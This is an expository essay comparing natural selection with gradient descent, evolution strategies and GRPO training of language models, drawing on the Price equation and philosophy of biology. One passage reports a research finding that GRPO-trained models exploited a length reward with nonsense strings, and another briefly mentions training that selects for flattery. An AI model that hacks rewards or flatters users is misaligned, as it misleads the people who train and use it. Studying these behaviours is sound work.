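Oliver Sourbut, who defended the idea of competing steps, has made a similar argument about natural selection. In his basic model, a parent splits into a perfect clone and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of winning rises with its fitness advantage, but the model does not specify how quickly. In this respect his argument is more general than that of Whitelam and colleagues, which relies on a particular acceptance rule. The conclusion is the same, because mutations up the fitness gradient win more often than their mirror images, while sideways movements cancel.

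The argument needs several assumptions, and Sourbut stresses that none of them is wholly true of nature:

- The fitness function stays fixed, whatever the rest of the population is like.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length, so it has a gradient. Real genomes consist of discrete letters.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction. If some are more common, as they are in real genomes, the average step leans towards them.
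- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- There are only one or two individuals, and they do not exchange genes.

Sourbut then relaxes the last assumption. If each mutation in a larger population spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises, the argument applies to whole populations instead of individuals. The argument also works if many mutations circulate at once, as long as the population keeps mixing its genes. Each mutation that eventually spreads to everyone then adds a step that points uphill on average. This version rules out speciation, since a species that split in two would stop mixing.

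The most damaging assumption may be that the fitness function is fixed. The advantage of a long neck, for example, depends on how many other giraffes can reach the same leaves. Sourbut accepts that when fitness depends on the population, natural selection resembles gradient descent only locally. He thinks that over longer periods it is more like training a program against copies of itself.

### The dispute over "equivalent"

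Sourbut described his result as a mathematical equivalence between natural selection and SGD. The commenter nostalgebraist raised three main objections to this claim.

The first was noise, which in SGD comes from sampling the data and so has a structure that random mutation lacks. Suppose half the training examples have a slope of 1 for each of two parameters, and the other half have a slope of −1 for each. The slopes average to zero, but a step of SGD on any one example moves both parameters up or both down. Symmetric mutations would move them in opposite directions half the time. Sourbut agreed that his model does not reproduce this pattern, but replied that a more detailed model, with varying environments in place of varying data, could produce similar correlations. He considered the distribution of the noise a minor detail.

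The second was step size. The learning rate can depend on the gradient in Sourbut's model, but not in plain gradient descent. Sourbut answered that many popular training methods also adjust their step size, and he doubted that the differences between them affect the conclusions people want to draw from the comparison. Nostalgebraist replied that developers keep inventing such methods because the differences matter. He also pointed out that SGD works well with fairly large steps, while the proof covers only infinitesimal ones.

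Whitelam and colleagues answer Nostalgebraist's question about when the learning rate would be constant. Under their acceptance rule, it is constant at βσ²/2 for any finite β. It is not constant when β is infinite, because the step keeps the same length as the slope flattens. Their result does not answer the objection about noise, but they claim only a match with gradient descent plus independent noise in each parameter, not with SGD.

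The third objection was to the word "equivalent", which nostalgebraist took to mean the same in every respect under the stated conditions. He added that the appearance of the gradient is unsurprising. If mutations favour no direction and are too small for curvature to matter, the gradient is the only direction in the problem, so the average step must lie along it. If that were enough for equivalence, almost any method that relies on losses or slopes would be equivalent to gradient descent.

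This objection seems right, and is the most important of the three. A result that follows from symmetry alone holds for a huge range of processes, so we can't use it to identify which of them is at work. Sourbut later described his models more modestly, as part of a broad family of stochastic gradient methods, and accepted that calling them "SGD" without qualification might mislead. He still defends the simplified models as capturing the spirit of natural selection.

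### A closer match to SGD

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started from an established model in population genetics, in which each new mutation has time to spread through the population before another arises. They turned it into a class of algorithms that score random changes one at a time, without averaging them, and keep the best. They proved that if the loss is smooth and the gradient is not zero, the best mutant converges to the step SGD would take as the number of mutants grows towards infinity and the steps shrink towards zero.

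This theorem partly answers nostalgebraist's objection about noise. The algorithm scores its mutants on the same small sample of data that SGD would use, so it has the same sampling noise. In the example with two parameters, the best of many mutants would move both parameters in the same direction, as SGD does.

The difficulty is the number of mutants needed to find one close to the direction SGD would take. One random direction in six lies within 30 degrees of it when a network has two parameters, but only about one in 10^31 does when it has 100. Kucharavy and colleagues accept that coming this close is unrealistic in any network with more than 100 parameters.

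They nevertheless trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise digits, using only 20 mutants per step. Its accuracy passed 60% after 800 steps, where guessing would give 10%. They suggest that a mutant does not have to match any particular gradient, because SGD's own steps vary so much in direction. When they computed steps from different samples of four images, the most common angle between two steps was about 80 degrees.

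The average drift explains this success, not the theorem about infinitely many mutants. By Whitelam's formula, the best of 20 small mutants in a network of this size points about 89 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. That is still slightly downhill on average, and the small descents add up over 800 steps. Kucharavy and colleagues also found that the angles between mutations that lowered the loss looked just like the angles between random mutations. Two runs can therefore improve at the same rate while taking steps in almost unrelated directions.

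In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls the result of Whitelam and colleagues mathematically sound but "scientifically inert for the evolutionary biologist", because its acceptance rule comes from physics rather than population genetics. He considers the work of Kucharavy and colleagues more faithful to biology, though limited to basic SGD. He himself follows the average genome of each group within an asexual population, and shows how much random drift a simulation must add for the groups to recombine into the whole. In this approach, a gradient step describes a change in a group's average genome, the kind of change the Price equation describes in general, and no organism has to take the step.

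### What an average cannot reveal

In the giraffe example, the drought raised the average neck length by 8 centimetres. The average would have risen by the same amount if all 100 animals had stretched their necks by 8 centimetres. Equal averages are therefore weak evidence about mechanism, because Lewontin's distinction concerns what happens to the individuals, which the average doesn't measure.

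The correspondence does show that undirected mutations and a simple acceptance rule can produce the same steady path to lower loss as gradient descent, so such a path is not evidence of directed change. An argument about AI that relies only on gradual movement towards lower loss therefore applies to both methods, and calling either one "selection" in that argument does little harm.

Other arguments depend on details that are lost in the average. For example, mutation with infinite β rejects every change that makes a network perform worse, but plain gradient descent accepted the long step that raised the loss from 11 to 27. An argument that training eliminates all such changes is therefore right about this kind of mutation but wrong about plain gradient descent.

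The reverse happens with parameters that have no effect on the training loss. Plain gradient descent never moves them, because their slopes are zero. Random mutation moves them at every accepted step, and nothing corrects the drift. With σ = 0.01, such a parameter would typically drift by about 1 after 10,000 steps. If it supported an ability that the training task never used, mutation could destroy that ability, whereas gradient descent would preserve it.

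The two methods can also reach different final weights. In the chain of two multiplications, gradient descent could not leave the point where a and b were both zero. A mutation that raised both to 0.1 would lower the loss from 25 to about 24.8, and the rule would accept it. Mutations can also be large, and Zhao trained some networks solely by setting randomly chosen weights to zero whenever this did not raise the loss. These networks learned to classify all their training digits correctly, and one had only about a third of its weights left.

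At finite β, averaging the parameters over many runs can give a network that no run produces. Whitelam and colleagues show that a long run visits each setting of the parameters with probability proportional to e^(−βU), so it never settles at the lowest loss. If the loss is a simple bowl with 100 parameters and β is 100, the loss in a typical run hovers about 0.5 above the minimum. The averaged parameters lie at the minimum, where gradient descent would end.

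## A population whose average improves while no member changes

In the purest variational case, selection alone changes the population's average, and no individual changes. A population of giraffes might have four equally common types, whose necks exceed some baseline by 0, 1, 2 and 3 units. For simplicity, each animal has a single parent and exactly resembles it. Each animal leaves 1, 2, 3 or 4 offspring, respectively, and then dies.

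There are now ten offspring for every four parents. The types' shares have changed from 0.25 each to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the mean trait value has risen from 1.5 to 2.0. No individual's neck has grown, and every offspring is the same as its parent.

### The Price equation

George Price, who had been a chemist and a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to split any change of this kind into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation step by step. In words, it is:

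mean fitness × change in the mean trait = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × difference between offspring and parent)

*Fitness* here is the number of offspring. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if they tend to be high together. In the example, the average of fitness times trait is (0 + 2 + 6 + 12)/4 = 5, and the product of the averages is 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, so the covariance is 1.25. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 2.5 gives 0.5, which equals the change in the mean trait. The other term is zero because offspring match their parents.

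Gardner calls the covariance the *selection* term and the other part the *transmission* term. Suppose instead that every giraffe leaves the same number of offspring, but each offspring's neck is 0.5 longer than its parent's. The mean again rises by 0.5, but now the covariance is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. Lewontin's distinction therefore corresponds fairly closely to these two terms, though not perfectly, because the transmission term covers everything other than selection, including harmful changes.

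Price also showed that the selection term equals a slope multiplied by a variance. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 1.25 here. Fitness rises by 1 for each unit of neck length, which is 0.4 of mean fitness, so the slope is 0.4 and the selection term is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5.

This looks much like a step of gradient descent, in which a parameter moves by a slope multiplied by a step size. A network with a single parameter at 1.5 would make the same move if a developer trained it to raise the logarithm of this fitness with a step size of 1.25. The variance among the giraffes corresponds to the step size.

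### Averages and shares

In 1979, the biologist Russell Lande extended the formula to several traits at once. In his equation, the changes in the trait averages equal a table of variances and covariances multiplied by a list of slopes, one for each trait. Each slope measures how relative fitness varies with that trait when the others stay the same.

Suppose giraffes' neck length has a variance of 1, their front-leg length has a variance of 0.25, and the covariance is 0.3. Longer necks improve survival, with a slope of 0.4, while leg length makes no difference. Average neck length then increases by 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and average leg length by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Average leg length increases only because giraffes with long necks tend to have long legs. Plain gradient descent would not change leg length, since its slope is zero.

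The *replicator equation* tracks each type's share of the population instead of the trait averages. Each share grows at a rate equal to the share multiplied by the difference between the type's fitness and the mean fitness. To get the change over a whole generation, we also divide by the mean fitness. The longest-necked giraffes' share therefore grows by 0.25 × (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.15, from 0.25 to 0.4.

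*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) includes a proof that the replicator equation also climbs a gradient, that of mean fitness, given a particular way of measuring distance between two sets of shares. By that measure, adding one percentage point to a rare type is a longer move than adding one to a common type. The population's shares move along this gradient without any individual giraffe changing.

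The match also depends on that measure of distance. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) compares the replicator equation with ordinary gradient training of the numbers that set the shares in a mixture. Both concentrate the mixture on the best options, but ordinary gradient training is a "warped" version of the replicator equation. If two options tie for best and start with shares in a ratio of three to one, the replicator equation preserves that ratio, while ordinary gradient training does not.

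### When variation runs out

Selection reduces the variance that it depends on. If the giraffes keep reproducing at the same rates, the changes in the mean shrink quickly:

| Round | Shares at the start | Mean | Variance | Slope ÷ mean fitness | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
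| 3 | 0.03, 0.13, 0.30, 0.53 | 2.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.08, 0.27, 0.64 | 2.54 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

An even longer neck would still help in round 11, but almost every giraffe is now the same type. The mean can approach 3 but never pass it. In the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero however fit it would be. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) states that once the variation in the trait is gone, "there is no selection".

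The network with one parameter has no such limit, because it can reach a value without copying a network that already has it. With its step size fixed at 1.25, it goes from 1.5 to 2.0, 2.42, 2.78 and 3.11, passing 3 on the fourth step.

A population's average can also rise where the gradient is zero. Suppose the four types leave 1, 1, 1 and 7 offspring, because extra neck length is useless until it reaches the lowest branches, somewhere between 2 and 3 units. The mean still rises from 1.5 to 2.4, since some giraffes already have the longest necks. A network at 1.5 would have a gradient of zero and would not move.

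Mutation can restore the variation, though in nature this may take a long time. Programmers can also restore it deliberately. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, draws its candidates from a normal distribution around the current parameters and adjusts the distribution's width in each direction as it runs, so the candidates keep varying.

### Frank's single law

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks the resemblance between these formulas reflects something deeper. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, proposes one law for natural selection and most learning algorithms:

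Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ is a list of parameters or trait averages, and Δθ is the change in it. The *force* f is usually the slope of performance. The *metric* M rescales the movement in each direction. The *bias* b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise that averages zero. Frank measures performance, which should rise, instead of the loss that developers usually try to reduce.

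| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances in the population | Slopes of fitness across its members | Differences between offspring and parents | Chance in survival and reproduction |
| SGD | A step size | Slopes at the current parameters | None | Error from sampling the data |
| Adam | A step size for each parameter, smaller where recent slopes were steep or noisy | Slopes at the current parameters | Momentum | Error from sampling the data |

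Frank derives the law from the Price equation, with Mf coming from the selection term and b from the transmission term. To get from a population to a single network, he shrinks the differences between members to zero, so that the slopes measured across the population become the gradient at a point. This also shrinks the variances to zero, which would make Mf zero, so he replaces them with a metric from another source, such as the developer's step size. He justifies this by noting that M, f, b and ξ are enough to calculate where the parameters go, and that knowing each type's share of the population would not change the result.

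The algebra is correct and useful. It helps explain why similar formulas appear in different fields, and a good method of estimating curvature in one field may work in another. Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, and the derivation as "simply a notational partition of change". But he also makes the much stronger claim that natural selection, SGD and Adam are "special cases of the same underlying process".

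The stronger claim doesn't follow, because we need the shares of the types to tell a variational change from a transformational one, and Frank can leave those shares out of the calculation. If we apply the original Price equation to a single network, the "population" has one member, whose share is 1 before and after the step. The covariance across one member is zero, so the whole gradient step belongs to the transmission term. In Frank's law, the step appears in what was originally the selection term.

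With weight decay, Frank puts the gradient in the force term and the shrinkage of the parameters in the bias term. In his derivation, force changes an average only by changing frequencies, while bias changes the members directly. But in a training run, the computer adds both to the same stored parameter in the same step, so the division may be convenient but no longer separates selection from direct change.

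Gardner's account of selection supports the same conclusion. He argues that every kind of selection can be written as a covariance, but "not every covariance admits a selection interpretation". For a covariance to count as selection, one of its two quantities must be a fitness, the factor by which something's share of a whole grows or shrinks. There must also be a collection of competing units to select from. Plain gradient descent has no competing units and no shares.

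Frank's partial answer is that SGD becomes a kind of population method when noise dominates. The network then wanders, and its positions over time resemble a population spread out in space. This is a reasonable way to predict where the network is likely to be, but the positions are those of one network at different times, and they don't compete or multiply.

The older distinction also still applies to Frank's own examples. In some game-playing programs, one network learns for a while against the predictions of a frozen copy, and then its learned parameters overwrite the copy's. Frank compares this to "Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits". He contrasts such methods with ones that let each network learn but pass on only the parameters it started with, as in genetic inheritance.

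### The same numbers from jars and songs

The same equation can describe very different processes. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) describes a formal similarity between the replicator equation and Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Suppose four jars each hold ten balls, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 red balls respectively. Someone picks a jar at random and draws a red ball. The probabilities that it came from each jar are now 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same numbers as for the giraffes. If the person puts the ball back and draws another red one from the same jar, the probabilities match the giraffes' shares at the start of round 3. These probabilities changed because one person revised their beliefs, without any jar dying or reproducing.

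Sometimes even the history of a population's average looks the same under different processes. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before. He tracked how unpredictable their songs were, in three versions of the simulation:

- Singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately on average.
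- Learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details, so their own songs came out slightly simpler.
- Learners preferred singers with complicated songs, but forgot so much that their own songs came out simpler anyway.

The three curves are almost identical, and the songs get steadily simpler in each. Selection explains only the first curve. The second version has no selection, and in the third, selection works against the trend. The two terms of the Price equation distinguish the three cases, but only because Nettle knew who had learned from whom.

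Nettle points out that biologists can usually skip this check. DNA copying is faithful and mutation is undirected, so the transmission term is normally about zero and steady improvement is evidence of selection. We can't assume the term is about zero for networks, because gradient descent works entirely through changes in transmission.

In *Mathematical Structure of Coordination between Individual Learning and Populational Evolution*, Nakashima (2021) classes gradient descent as "individual learning", in which one agent uses information to update its own solution. He distinguishes this from "populational evolution", in which agents process no information about the problem and better solutions spread because their carriers leave more descendants. He then combines the two by running many optimisations in parallel and copying the more successful ones, and proves that this always does better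 than the same runs without copying. Selection among the runs therefore adds to the improvement that comes from learning within each run.

### Sober's classroom

The difference also affects what we can explain about an individual. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom in which every child can read at a certain level. If the school admitted only children who could already do so, that explains why the room is full of readers, but not why any one of them can read, since that child would have read just as well if the school had admitted everybody. If the children instead learned to read in the room, we can explain the class by explaining how each child learned.

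Sober believed natural selection works like the admissions test. In his view, selection explains why a trait is common in a population, while inheritance and development explain why a particular animal has it. Philosophers call this the Negative View.

Karen Neander replied that an admissions test is a poor model for evolution, because natural selection is cumulative. Suppose a useful organ requires mutation A and then mutation B, and B occurs in one birth in a million. If ten animals with A are born each generation, the chance that B arises in one of them is about 1 in 100,000 per generation. If selection spreads A until 100,000 are born with it each generation, the chance rises to nearly 1 in 10. Selection therefore helps create the combination as well as preserve it. Neander concluded that it also helps explain why individuals have the traits they do.

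Her argument shows that selection affects which traits arise, but it's less clear that selection explains why a particular animal has the traits it has. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) reconstructs Sober's later defence as the argument that a different pattern of selection would have produced different animals rather than the same animals with different traits, because an animal with different parents would be a different animal. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen, 2019) adds that Neander's side has no worked-out theory of which other parents an animal could have had.

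Birch accepts the point about parents but thinks Sober's test for a good explanation is too strict. Suppose a dark moth's parents carried the gene for dark colour, in a place where pale moths never survive to breed. If its parents had been pale, the moth would not have been pale, because it would not have existed. So by Sober's test the parents' genes do not help explain the moth's colour, which is absurd. Birch prefers to ask what has to change in the most plausible story in which the moth is pale. In that story pale parents survive, so selection against them has to be weaker, and selection becomes part of the explanation.

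Witteveen still defends Sober. He argues that asking why a moth is dark rather than pale takes for granted that the moth exists, so a cause that only determines whether it exists doesn't answer the question. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks the two sides are partly addressing different questions. One side wants to explain the whole fact that an animal has a trait, while the other wants to explain only why it has that trait rather than an alternative. Cheng considers both questions legitimate, but holds that the Negative View has exceptions, such as genes that pass between living organisms. A bacterium can pick up a gene from a neighbour, so selection can affect which gene it gets by making some genes more common nearby.

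### Why this network does what it does

A network trained by gradient descent is like the children who learned to read in the room, and it passes even Sober's strict test. The two-parameter network that started at (0, 0) moved towards w1 = 3 because its loss was lowest there. If the loss had been lowest at w1 = −3, the same network would have moved the other way. We can explain what training did to this network without imagining a different one with different parents, so we don't need to settle the dispute between Sober and Neander.

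The comparison with selection is no stronger if each step creates a new network, in which case the later versions would not have existed under a different loss. The gradient would then explain how each version came to differ from its parent, which Sober attributed to inheritance and development rather than to selection.

This makes some common claims about AI stronger than the word "selection" suggests. If a developer says that training literally selected for flattery, then on Sober's view this explains why flattering models are common, but not why any particular model flatters people. If gradient descent produced the flattery, the training also explains why a particular model flatters people, because different feedback could have made the same model behave differently.

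The same loss can lead to different parameters, so we can't explain why a network has the parameters it does from the loss alone. We also need to know its starting point and the order of its data, much as we might need to know what a child could already read and which books came next.

The network that a computer mutates at random is a harder case. Chance explains the form of each mutation, and the acceptance rule explains which ones the computer kept, as the admissions test explains who is in the room. Over thousands of rounds, however, Neander's point partly applies even without a population, because the mutations kept early on determine which later ones will lower the loss. The rule therefore helps determine what the final network can do.

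## Language models trained from many sampled variants

A language model first learns to predict text by gradient descent. Developers then often train it further on tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or code. At this stage they commonly generate many variants before each change to the model. In evolution strategies, the variants are altered copies of the model. *Reinforcement learning* rewards a model's outputs instead of supplying the right ones, and in one widely used kind the variants are different answers from the same model. Both methods score and discard real alternatives, but they change a single network.

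### Copies that nobody keeps

Evolution strategies start from a parent model with parameters θ and repeat four steps:

1. The computer makes N copies and adds noise to every parameter. Copy i has parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes.
2. It tests each copy on the task and records a reward, Rᵢ.
3. It turns each reward into a *z-score*, Zᵢ, by subtracting the average reward of the N copies and dividing by their standard deviation.
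4. It moves the parent to θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N), where α is the step size.

The parent moves towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. No copy becomes the next parent. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the computer makes each copy temporarily by adding noise to the model, tests it, and then subtracts the same noise. It stores only the random seed that regenerates the noise, not the copy itself.

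The new parent can also differ from the old one in a way that no copy did. To save computation, each copy in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) differs from the parent by *low-rank* matrices, whose rows are all mixtures of a few patterns. The new parent differs from the old one by a weighted sum of many such matrices, which is not restricted to a few patterns and had full rank in the paper's experiments.

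A parent can improve even when all its copies are worse. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, its loss is (w − 3)², and its reward is minus the loss. The parent is at 2.9, with a loss of 0.01. Noise of +0.5 and −0.5 gives copies at 3.4 and 2.4, with losses of 0.16 and 0.36. Both are worse than the parent, but their rewards have z-scores of +1 and −1, so the parent moves up by α. If α is 0.05, it reaches 2.95 and its loss falls to 0.0025. A method that accepts only improved mutants would have rejected both copies and stayed at 2.9.

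Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found the same thing in large models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on small Sudoku puzzles and on an arithmetic task, using 30 noisy copies per round. Early in training, many copies beat the parent. Later almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. When the noise was small enough for some copies to beat the parent, training on Sudoku made much less progress.

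They also tried moving the parent along only the best of the 30 noise lists, shrunk to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted sum. Each noise list has a tiny component along the gradient and an enormous one perpendicular to it. Under the simplifying assumption that reward is linear in the parameters, the weighted sum has a component of length α along the gradient and a perpendicular component of length about α√(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. Averaging over 30 copies therefore shortens the perpendicular component by a factor of about 5.5, but in a model with 7 billion parameters it is still about 15,000 times as long as the component along the gradient.

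Such noisy steps can still work because sideways movement does harm only where the loss curves upwards, as Whitelam argued about random mutation. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that trained language models sit in a broad basin, where a few kinds of change matter for a new task and many directions lead to improvement. Larger models also seem to need fewer copies. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with 16 and 64 copies. Using 16 instead of 64 lowered the reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

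### Results against reinforcement learning

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* trained seven Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each run used 30 copies of the model per round for 500 rounds. Accuracy on new problems rose by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods given the same number of evaluations. The evolution strategies runs all used the same settings, while the team tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model.

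Later comparisons are much closer. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* also trained the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown:

| Countdown accuracy, same starting model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| *Evolution Strategies at Scale* | 37% | 14–15% |
| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | 53% | 56% |

The lower row gives peak accuracy during training, so the figures aren't fully comparable. But the jump for GRPO suggests that much of the original advantage came from a weak baseline. In the later paper, GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons across two models and four tasks.

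Other results are mixed. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found evolution strategies ahead by 1.5 to 5 points on all four of its tasks when they ran for 300 rounds. On school mathematics problems, *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports five-model averages of 72.1% for evolution strategies, 73.3% for GRPO, and 73.5% for its own modified evolution strategy. The methods differ more in their side effects than in their accuracy.

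One side effect is *reward hacking*, the exploitation of flaws in the reward. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* compared evolution strategies with GRPO on this by rewarding a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless they were penalised strongly enough for departing from their original behaviour, but models trained with evolution strategies never did. In the same experiment, the reward varied less between runs with evolution strategies. Over four runs, its standard deviation was 0.004 or 0.008, depending on the settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

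The paper's explanation is that a distribution of solutions is harder to exploit than a single solution. This is plausible, since altered copies will rarely share a hack that depends on precise parameters, but it would not apply to a cruder hack that survives small changes to the parameters. The experiment also used only one model and two training questions.

### The dispute over forgetting

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* trained a model on Countdown with either evolution strategies or GRPO, and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Under evolution strategies, HellaSwag accuracy fell about 10% below its best level, and it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. Evolution strategies also moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

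Hoy and colleagues explain this distance as a random walk. Even if the rewards contained no information, the parent would move a little in a random direction each round, and after T rounds its expected squared distance from the start would be α²Td/N. With d at about 4 billion parameters, α = 0.00075 and N = 30, the formula gives distances of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. A model trained on the same tasks with GRPO moved only 1.00 and 1.84, even with the penalty for departing from the original model switched off.

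Almost all the movement under evolution strategies is therefore noise. Most of it also makes no difference to performance on the trained tasks, since models part of the way between the two methods' final parameters performed about as well as the final models.

Training with evolution strategies can still damage other abilities. After a model trained on four tasks in a row, with 100 rounds each, its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. With 300 rounds per task, evolution strategies caused clear losses on the earlier tasks. Even with 100 rounds per task, a Llama model's Countdown accuracy fell from 37% to 20% while it trained on the other three tasks, whereas with GRPO it rose from 38% to 40%.

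Ba and colleagues dispute that moving a model a long distance means it will forget. In their experiments, evolution strategies moved models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but performance on other tasks mostly held up. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 examples per task, so overfitting could explain the forgetting they found too.

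Ba and colleagues also reset the smaller parameter changes to zero. At one threshold this undid between 78% and 93% of the changes, depending on the model, and performance on the trained task stayed about the same. This supports the random walk account, since most of the changes contributed little or nothing to the task, but it does not show that they are harmless on other tasks. A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and vary the noise by changing the number of copies. By the formula, using 3,000 copies instead of 30 would cut the distance to a tenth without changing how the method scores each copy.

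### Four answers to one question

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) creates variation in a model's answers instead of its parameters. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question in several ways.

Suppose the model gives four answers and a checking program awards them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The right answer gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. This is the same z-score that evolution strategies give to copies of a model.

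Backpropagation then calculates how each parameter affects the probability of each answer. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. We can calculate the size of the effect for a model that can give only these four answers and stores a score for each. An answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. All the scores start at zero, so each answer starts with a probability of 25%.

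Because the advantages add up to zero, one gradient step changes each score by the step size times the answer's advantage, divided by four. With a step size of 1, the right answer's score rises to 0.43 and each wrong answer's score falls to −0.14. The right answer now has a probability of 37%, and each wrong answer has 21%.

In a real model, the scores of all answers depend on the same billions of parameters, so a step based on one question also affects the answers to others. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. If a correct answer includes a pointless detour, the step makes the detour more likely too, much as average leg length rose among the giraffes because long legs went with long necks.

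### When answers behave like a population

The shares of the four answers changed as the shares of giraffe types did, but they don't always follow the replicator equation. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out when they do. Their analysis gives each kind of answer its own score and assumes small steps and enough samples for chance to average out. Even under these assumptions, plain gradient steps on the scores give a different equation.

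The two updates differ because gradient descent multiplies by an answer's probability twice and the replicator equation does so only once. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) briefly derives the slope for each score, which is the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. The scores of common answers therefore change more for the same difference from the average. Converting the new scores back into probabilities multiplies by the probability again.

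Suppose a model gives one right answer 30% of the time, a different right answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Under plain gradient steps, the more common right answer grows about 1.8 times as fast as the less common one, relative to their current shares. Rad and colleagues show that it eventually displaces the less common one, even though both receive the same reward.

Developers can recover the replicator equation by using the *natural gradient*, which measures distance so that changes to rare answers count for more. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives a related training rule for neural networks. A penalty for departing from the model's current probabilities has the same effect when steps are small. GRPO's usual penalty differs because it measures departure from a fixed reference model.

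This helps explain a difference in the trained models' range, which researchers measure with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on mathematics with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning did better with a single answer, but evolution strategies typically matched it with two and did better with more. With enough answers, some models did better before reinforcement learning than after it.

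Ba and colleagues found the same pattern. Their averages over six tasks for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters were:

| | One answer | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| After GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| After evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

This narrowing comes from the form of the gradient step, which favors common answers. Selection alone doesn't explain it, because the replicator equation preserves the ratio between equally good answers. Chance can also eliminate rare answers, because GRPO uses only a few samples per question. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, and the fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of samples.

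### A good answer that never comes up

When every sampled answer is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that there is then no gradient, apart from any penalty for departing from the reference model. If the right answer has a probability of one in a thousand and the model gives eight answers each time, it learns nothing from the question more than 99% of the time.

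If a developer supplies the right answer, gradient descent can raise its probability no matter how rarely the model would have produced it. Reinforcement learning lacks this advantage, but it doesn't require the developer to know the answer in advance.

Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can't reliably teach a model to do anything it couldn't already sometimes do. In their equations, an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, just as selection can't spread a type of giraffe that is missing from the population. But the equations treat each question separately. The limit holds for a single question in isolation, but it is less firm over a whole course of training. In a real network, practice on easier questions changes parameters that hard questions also use, so an answer can become likely enough to sample before anyone has rewarded it.

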